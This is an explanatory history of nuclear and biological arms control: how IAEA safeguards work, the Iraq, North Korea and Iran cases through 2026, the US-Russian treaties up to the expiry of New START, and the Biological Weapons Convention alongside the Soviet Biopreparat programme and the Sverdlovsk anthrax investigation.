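Most of humanity also had an interest in having fewer nuclear states. The treaty did not require either superpower to give up a weapon or open a weapons plant to the other, so it avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. The burden fell on countries that had no bomb yet. France and China did not want the superpowers to run the system and stayed out until 1992.

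### How safeguards work

The Acheson-Lilienthal report doubted that inspectors could judge a state's motives. The IAEA mostly avoids the question by counting material. A state first signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, reports all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear facilities. It must supply the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

Each plant then keeps accounts. If a store began the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, received 200 and shipped 150, it should hold 1,050, and inspectors weigh and sample the contents to check. Small discrepancies are normal, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. In a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, enough for many bombs. Accounting alone cannot rule out theft on that scale, so the IAEA also uses seals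 that show tampering and cameras that record what happens between visits. Its 2022 glossary lists tricks that inspectors look for, such as exaggerating losses, putting dummy fuel in place of real fuel, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

Most visits are routine inspections, which the safeguards agreement limits to "strategic points" in declared plants. The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection elsewhere if the state has not given it enough information to do its job. A government can refuse, but refusing is grounds for suspicion.

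Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. How quickly inspectors must notice depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already prepared everything else:

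- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal;
- 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds;
- 1 to 3 months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel;
- 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

These thresholds are disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If the critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb even if the IAEA met all its targets. But halving the plutonium value would roughly double the number of inspections, Moore estimates, and the IAEA is already short of money.

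If inspectors cannot confirm that all of a state's nuclear material is still in peaceful use, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can punish a state only by withdrawing its own help and privileges. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, a power Baruch had wanted to remove. These are the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the treaty.

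### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a party to the treaty since 1969, and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported that those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with far wider powers under the ceasefire terms found an enrichment programme that the Iraqis had expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash effort to build a bomb from uranium already under safeguards.

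Iraq was pursuing the bomb by two routes, one that the inspectors' accounts of nuclear material could never reveal and another that they might have revealed too late. The Gulf War stopped both, but if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have had a bomb before the inspectors knew about the programme.

In the early 1970s, governments negotiating the model safeguards agreement rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material that the state had reported. For the next twenty years the IAEA still looked almost entirely at declared plants, one at a time, more out of habit than because the law required it. Between 1991 and 1993 its Board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct.

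Inspectors needed more access to check that states' declarations were complete, so in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state can choose to sign. Under the protocol, a state reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can take samples of dust or soil outside declared locations to look for traces of enrichment and plutonium work, which are hard to clean away.

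At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only a safeguards agreement, and four had neither. A state with something to hide can decline the protocol, and the IAEA can then say much less about any activity outside declared plants. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

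### North Korea's exit

The IAEA first used its stricter approach on North Korea, which had joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Their samples did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the agency's Board backed a demand for access to two more sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

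The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, claiming it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed no penalty for leaving and adopted sanctions only after the first North Korean nuclear test, in October 2006. The parties never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid, and the United Nations' count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

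Early warning helps only if some government is able and willing to respond. In this case, the inspectors found the discrepancy within months, and the governments they warned had about a decade to act. But war on the Korean peninsula would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to artillery fire, and China did not want North Korea to collapse.

The case also exposes a weakness in Article X. A state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium while complying with the treaty, give three months' notice of withdrawal, and then build a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn suitable metal into bomb parts in less than two weeks, so it can do almost all the preparation legally.

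### How much of the gap the treaty explains

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five that the treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to describe the danger vividly, so the gap between his figures and today's count is a poor measure of what any treaty achieved.

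*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. As far as anyone knows, that is true of finished weapons, but North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member. The record also partly reflects which countries joined. Sweden gave up its weapons programme in the 1960s and then signed, so its restraint since then may owe little to membership.

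In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using each state's record with other agreements to estimate how willing it was to bind itself by treaty. After they adjusted for that willingness, members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and give states more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics also helps keep governments to their commitments.

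CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports on a review of 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It also considers whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all, and there are good reasons for doubt. A government's general willingness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to how much it wants nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined, and the few that stayed out are an unusual comparison group because India, Israel and Pakistan did so largely to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The treaty may also restrain countries outside it. Suppliers tightened their export rules after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. If such rules slowed non-members too,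 comparing members with non-members would understate the treaty's effect.

Alliances are a rival explanation. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, and all three had an American promise of protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme. The United States then threatened to withdraw its support, and the programme stopped. About 70 per cent of South Koreans tell pollsters that they want a national bomb, and politicians there raise the idea most readily when they doubt American protection. If the treaty were the main restraint, such doubts should have little effect on the debate.

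In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the treaty worked less as a bargain between states with and without the bomb than as a cartel of the strongest states, in which the superpowers cooperated to keep other states from getting the bomb. This explains why rivals wrote the treaty together. It also fits some of the treaty's failures, because a cartel works only while its members value the rule more than what they could gain by making an exception. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's bomb programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

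These explanations overlap. American pressure on South Korea would have been harder to justify, and easier to resist, if Seoul had not been breaking a promise that most of the world had also made. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Robert Einhorn, a former American arms control official, credits a combination of the norm, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, though nobody has convincingly measured by how much, and it had the backing of two powers that wanted this result for themselves. It would be a mistake to expect a similar treaty to work without that backing.

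### Iran after the war of 2026

Iran remains a party to the treaty, but the IAEA cannot say where Iran's most dangerous nuclear material is. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, after Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

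Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the stock remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board passed that resolution, the first such referral of Iran in twenty years, on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto action in the Council.

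Since June 2025, inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power station. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced in June 2025, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

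Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the request to see the damaged plants was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (Khaleej Times, 2026). This may be a convenient excuse, but the fear is as reasonable as Moscow's fear of a uranium survey in 1946.

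Iranian officials also blame the IAEA for the attacks. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the first war began a day after the Board's finding and the second a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. This timing makes cooperation harder to defend in Tehran, but it does not show that the reports caused the attacks, because such a campaign takes more than a day to prepare.

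In the spring of 2026, a group of Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty. Their colleague Ebrahim Rezaei said the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor stopped repeated strikes on nuclear sites, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament could pass an exit law at once, but the decision belonged to the top leadership, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026).

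Other governments could draw opposite lessons from North Korea and Iran. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was at war twice in nine months, which is a strong argument for getting the bomb quickly. But Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that had been producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the great majority of members have never given anyone a reason to attack them.

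### The Review Conference of 2026

The parties met in New York for four weeks, ending on 22 May 2026, and failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), a report from the conference, attributes the failure mainly to one sentence, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to a decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) questions whether agreement on Iran would have been enough, since another dispute might have ended the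 talks.

The treaty still binds its members, because its obligations do not depend on these documents. But the drafting showed how the nuclear powers regard their own obligations. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight and lost passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments that would have bound them, even while quarrelling over Ukraine, Iran and nuclear testing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them afterwards not to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states did not keep theirs. The next conference is due in 2031.

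## American and Russian limits on nuclear arsenals, 1972 to 2026

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed a series of treaties limiting their nuclear weapons. Most covered strategic weapons, which have the range to reach the other country's homeland. The two governments were rivals, and no world authority enforced the terms. Each monitored the other's compliance, and the main penalty for cheating was that the other side would stop complying too. The last of the treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

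| Treaty | Main limit on each side | Means of checking | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites of 100 interceptors, later one | Satellites and other remote sensing | United States left in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | The same | Expired in 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | The same, with rules for counting warheads | Never in force |
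| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001 | United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections and shared test data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in 2026 |

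### Why the first treaty limited defences

When American leaders proposed limiting missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that protecting cities from attack was not threatening. The Americans worried that missile defences would help a country that attacked first by protecting it from retaliation.

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. If the other side fires all its warheads, 900 get through, so the interceptors offer almost no protection. But if the country with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of the enemy's warheads on the ground, only 100 are left to fire back, and the interceptors could stop them all. The rival has to plan for that case. It might build another 1,000 warheads, so that 200 would survive and 100 would get through. The interceptors would then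 have led the rival to double its arsenal without adding any safety.

The ABM Treaty kept both countries open to retaliation by limiting each to two sites of up to 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, while the United States opened one in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. Both sides gave up interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. They also agreed to put new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards. A nationwide defence would have had to start with large radars, which took years to build, so this rule gave each side years of warning if the other began one.

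Both governments had selfish reasons to sign the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, and each side expected the other to overwhelm them more cheaply by adding warheads. Under the treaty, each agreed to leave most of its own people undefended. Ronald Reagan, among others, found that intolerable, and in 1983 he began a large research programme on missile defence.

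### What satellites could and could not see

Each side checked the other's compliance through "national technical means", the treaty's deliberately vague term for satellites, radars and listening posts that a state operates without entering the other's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide its own forces from that equipment. A joint commission heard complaints in private.

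Verifying the 1972 limits by satellite avoided a problem that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Under that plan, any survey of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb. By 1972 satellites had already photographed the missile fields, and the missile submarines stayed hidden, so letting the other side keep looking added little risk.

Satellite monitoring caught at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The dispute lasted six years, but the United States could wait because one radar gave the Soviet Union no usable defence.

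In 1972 the American and Soviet governments limited missile silos and submarines, which they could count by satellite, but not warheads, because satellite images did not show how many each missile carried.

### How the race moved from missiles to warheads

The SALT I agreement, signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which was ahead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). These let one missile drop several warheads on different targets. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, and because the agreement did not cover them, they were the easiest way left to expand an arsenal.

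The American missile force of the late 1970s shows how much difference that made. All of its launchers complied with the freeze.

| American missiles | Launchers | Separate targets per missile | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II and Titan II, on land | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III, on land | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris, on submarines | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon, on submarines | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
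| Total | 1,710 | | 7,274 |

With one target per missile, the 1,710 American launchers could have hit 1,710 targets. MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, more than quadrupled that number without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs from 1975. Its largest missile, which NATO called the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so its 308 silos could hold up to 3,080 warheads.

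MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Submarines at sea limited the danger, because enough of them would survive to retaliate.

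American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had largely removed that reason. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the 1972 agreements, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs.

SALT II capped the number of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and the number of warheads on each type of missile. Because neither side could look inside the other's missiles, the negotiators counted every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. Each side could observe the other's tests with radars and listening posts. President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments said they would observe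 it anyway, until Reagan abandoned it in 1986.

### Inspectors on the ground

By the 1980s the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe, and the United States had responded with Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in around ten minutes. Under the INF Treaty both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the larger cut because he wanted the Pershings gone and thought the arms race was ruining his country.

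Gorbachev also accepted foreign inspectors, which Stalin had refused. Americans watched the destruction of Soviet missiles, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States, with their permanent post in Utah. The total ban made inspection simpler, because a single missile of the banned type was proof of a violation. The INF Treaty still allowed substitution, since similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal and each side could keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed.

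START I went further by limiting warheads directly. Each side could count the warheads on selected missiles during inspections, and each shared the data its missiles transmitted in test flights.

New START reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads, carried on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes a separate ceiling of 800 that included launchers and bombers not in use. To verify warhead numbers, an inspector could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end, which were covered to hide their design.

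New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists updates regularly, estimates that Russia had 1,796 deployed strategic warheads at the beginning of 2026 and the United States had 1,670. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 because they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases. None of these treaties limited warheads in storage or most short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has an estimated 1,794.

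### Treaties and the end of the Cold War

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although government officials often credit arms control agreements. The Cold War had ended, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and neither Washington nor Moscow had much use for tens of thousands of weapons. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each publicly promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors.

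The earlier treaties did not shrink the arsenals. The world total rose from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972 to its peak while the superpowers were observing the SALT limits.

The treaties did have some effect. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles while the Soviet Union still existed, and it both benefited from the thaw in the Cold War and helped to end it. START I gave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan an agreed framework for dealing with the Soviet weapons left on their soil, and the last three gave theirs up. Inspections also reduced how much military planners had to guess, and planners who have to guess tend to assume the worst. That benefit is hard to measure, but the best sign of it is that both countries stayed near the New START limits for years after their relations had collapsed.

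### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used the words in his 1984 State of the Union address, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The statement fits both the national and the global framings, because a leader who cares only about his own country has reason to avoid a war it cannot win, and the rest of humanity has reason to want him to avoid it.

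American and Soviet policy partly reflected Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war could not be won. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's missile defence research. They signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Both countries still went on modernizing their arsenals and planning for nuclear war.

Later uses of the sentence have been followed by less restraint. The five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed it in January 2022 (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The next month Russia invaded Ukraine and used nuclear threats to deter other countries from interfering. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, August 2026) reports a change in American policy that is hard to reconcile with the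 sentence. Cuts followed the sentence in the 1980s because Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and Reagan was willing to deal with him, and those conditions could have produced a treaty without it.

### How the treaties ended

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted defences against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II in June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect. That 1993 treaty would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and was the most direct attempt to undo the spread of MIRVs.

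The United States built 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Moscow worried that the system might expand, or that it could intercept the missiles Russia had left after an American first strike. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. One is the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, which Russia says flew 14,000 km in an October 2025 test. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think it is probably several years from deployment. China has since joined the dispute, and in a joint statement in May 2026, Beijing and Moscow called Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang, in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

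In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and complained that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could use them to check the other's claims. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles in the banned range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia is now fielding the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry several warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia has fired the non-nuclear version at Ukraine and deployed the missile to Belarus.

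Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty's limits lasted longer. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American violations and Ukrainian strikes on its bomber bases, but said it would keep to the numerical limits, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A month later, a Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States also stopped publishing its figures.

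New START allowed one extension of five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Limits after February 2026

The two largest arsenals have no treaty limits for the first time since the 1970s. Russia said it intended to stay within the old limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those months ended in August, Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia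 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Either country could expand its deployed arsenal quickly by adding warheads to existing missiles, which SALT I did not limit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Russia would mainly use this method, while the United States could also reactivate empty launchers. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, and Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in reserve. Worldwide, military stockpiles have begun to grow again. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these stockpiles held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total number of warheads, including retired ones, is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they retired long ago.

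Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear arms when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats the Geneva sentence and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It contains no limits or timetable. According to Kommersant, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries. A week later the Russian news agency Bashinform quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that no separate three-way consultations were planned.

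China is the main obstacle to a new agreement. It has about 620 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and has long said that they should cut first. Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement at the summit left out the usual demand for deep cuts before any talks, which may signal a change. American planners also worry about three-way limits. If all three countries accepted the old ceiling of 1,550, the United States would face 3,100 warheads held by two countries that often act together. China could make the same complaint if the United States and Russia reconciled.

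The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests smaller first steps. The United States, Russia and China could warn one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the others, and China could open a crisis centre like those that Washington and Moscow still run. A more ambitious idea is a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China could accept this without giving anything up, since it is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills all its launchers. Without verification, the cap could become unstable. Like SALT I, it would also leave all three countries free to add warheads to the missiles they already have.

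## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. These weapons concern every country because some diseases spread from person to person, so an epidemic that one state started could spread worldwide, including to its own people.

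### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War, and its stocks in 1969 included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Public anger over the Vietnam War had spread to these programmes. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) recounts that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April because he expected the criticism to grow. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were dangerous and of little use to the United States. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return.

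Nixon's reasons mostly concerned the national interest. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and his speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying so bluntly. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them, but a poor country could make them for far less than the cost of a nuclear bomb. Meselson argued that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had an interest in keeping mass killing expensive, and that an American germ programme would teach others how to do it cheaply. Nixon also wanted the credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have managed it.

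Sears treated the negotiations that followed as a case of great powers acting together against a danger to humanity. The rest of the world did benefit, but this describes the outcome better than it describes Nixon's motives, because he was giving up weapons he did not need.

Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), limited the United States to defensive research but made an exception for work on "those offensive aspects" of germs that scientists needed to understand in order to plan a defence. Working out how an enemy might attack can involve many of the same experiments as planning an attack.

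### A ban that depends on purpose

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording in 1971. The parties to the treaty promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to make weapons to deliver them, to destroy any stocks within nine months, and not to help anyone else acquire them.

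The same bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The ban's wording is still useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But anyone checking compliance has to judge what a laboratory's owners intend. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had tried to avoid this problem by making any unlicensed activity a violation.

The ban gave nobody the job of checking compliance. The Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the American government doubted that inspections would work. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it expected to lose little if others cheated. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The British draft would also have banned research aimed at making weapons, but the superpowers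 removed that clause. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says the superpowers also removed on-site verification, but historians disagree about whether the British draft ever contained it.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Others worked under the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

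The programme went beyond older work. Under the code name Ferment, Biopreparat's scientists tried to genetically engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. A parallel programme, Ekology, targeted animals and crops. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind the West, and leading scientists had told the government that modern genetics would have military uses. The funding that followed gave them and their ministries a reason to continue the programme despite the ban.

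### How investigators traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials blamed spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Two Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, and Meselson and several colleagues thought the doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence.

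Meselson's team reached the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known, 57 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Infected meat would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

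The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April. Five army reservists had caught anthrax after attending classes that began that day at a base inside the strip. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of the day and hardly ever did so during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

This settled where the anthrax came from, but it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine, which the convention allows, and Meselson and colleagues left open what the staff had been doing. Even if the researchers had reached the city in 1979 and found the same evidence, the Soviet government could still have said the accident happened during defensive work.

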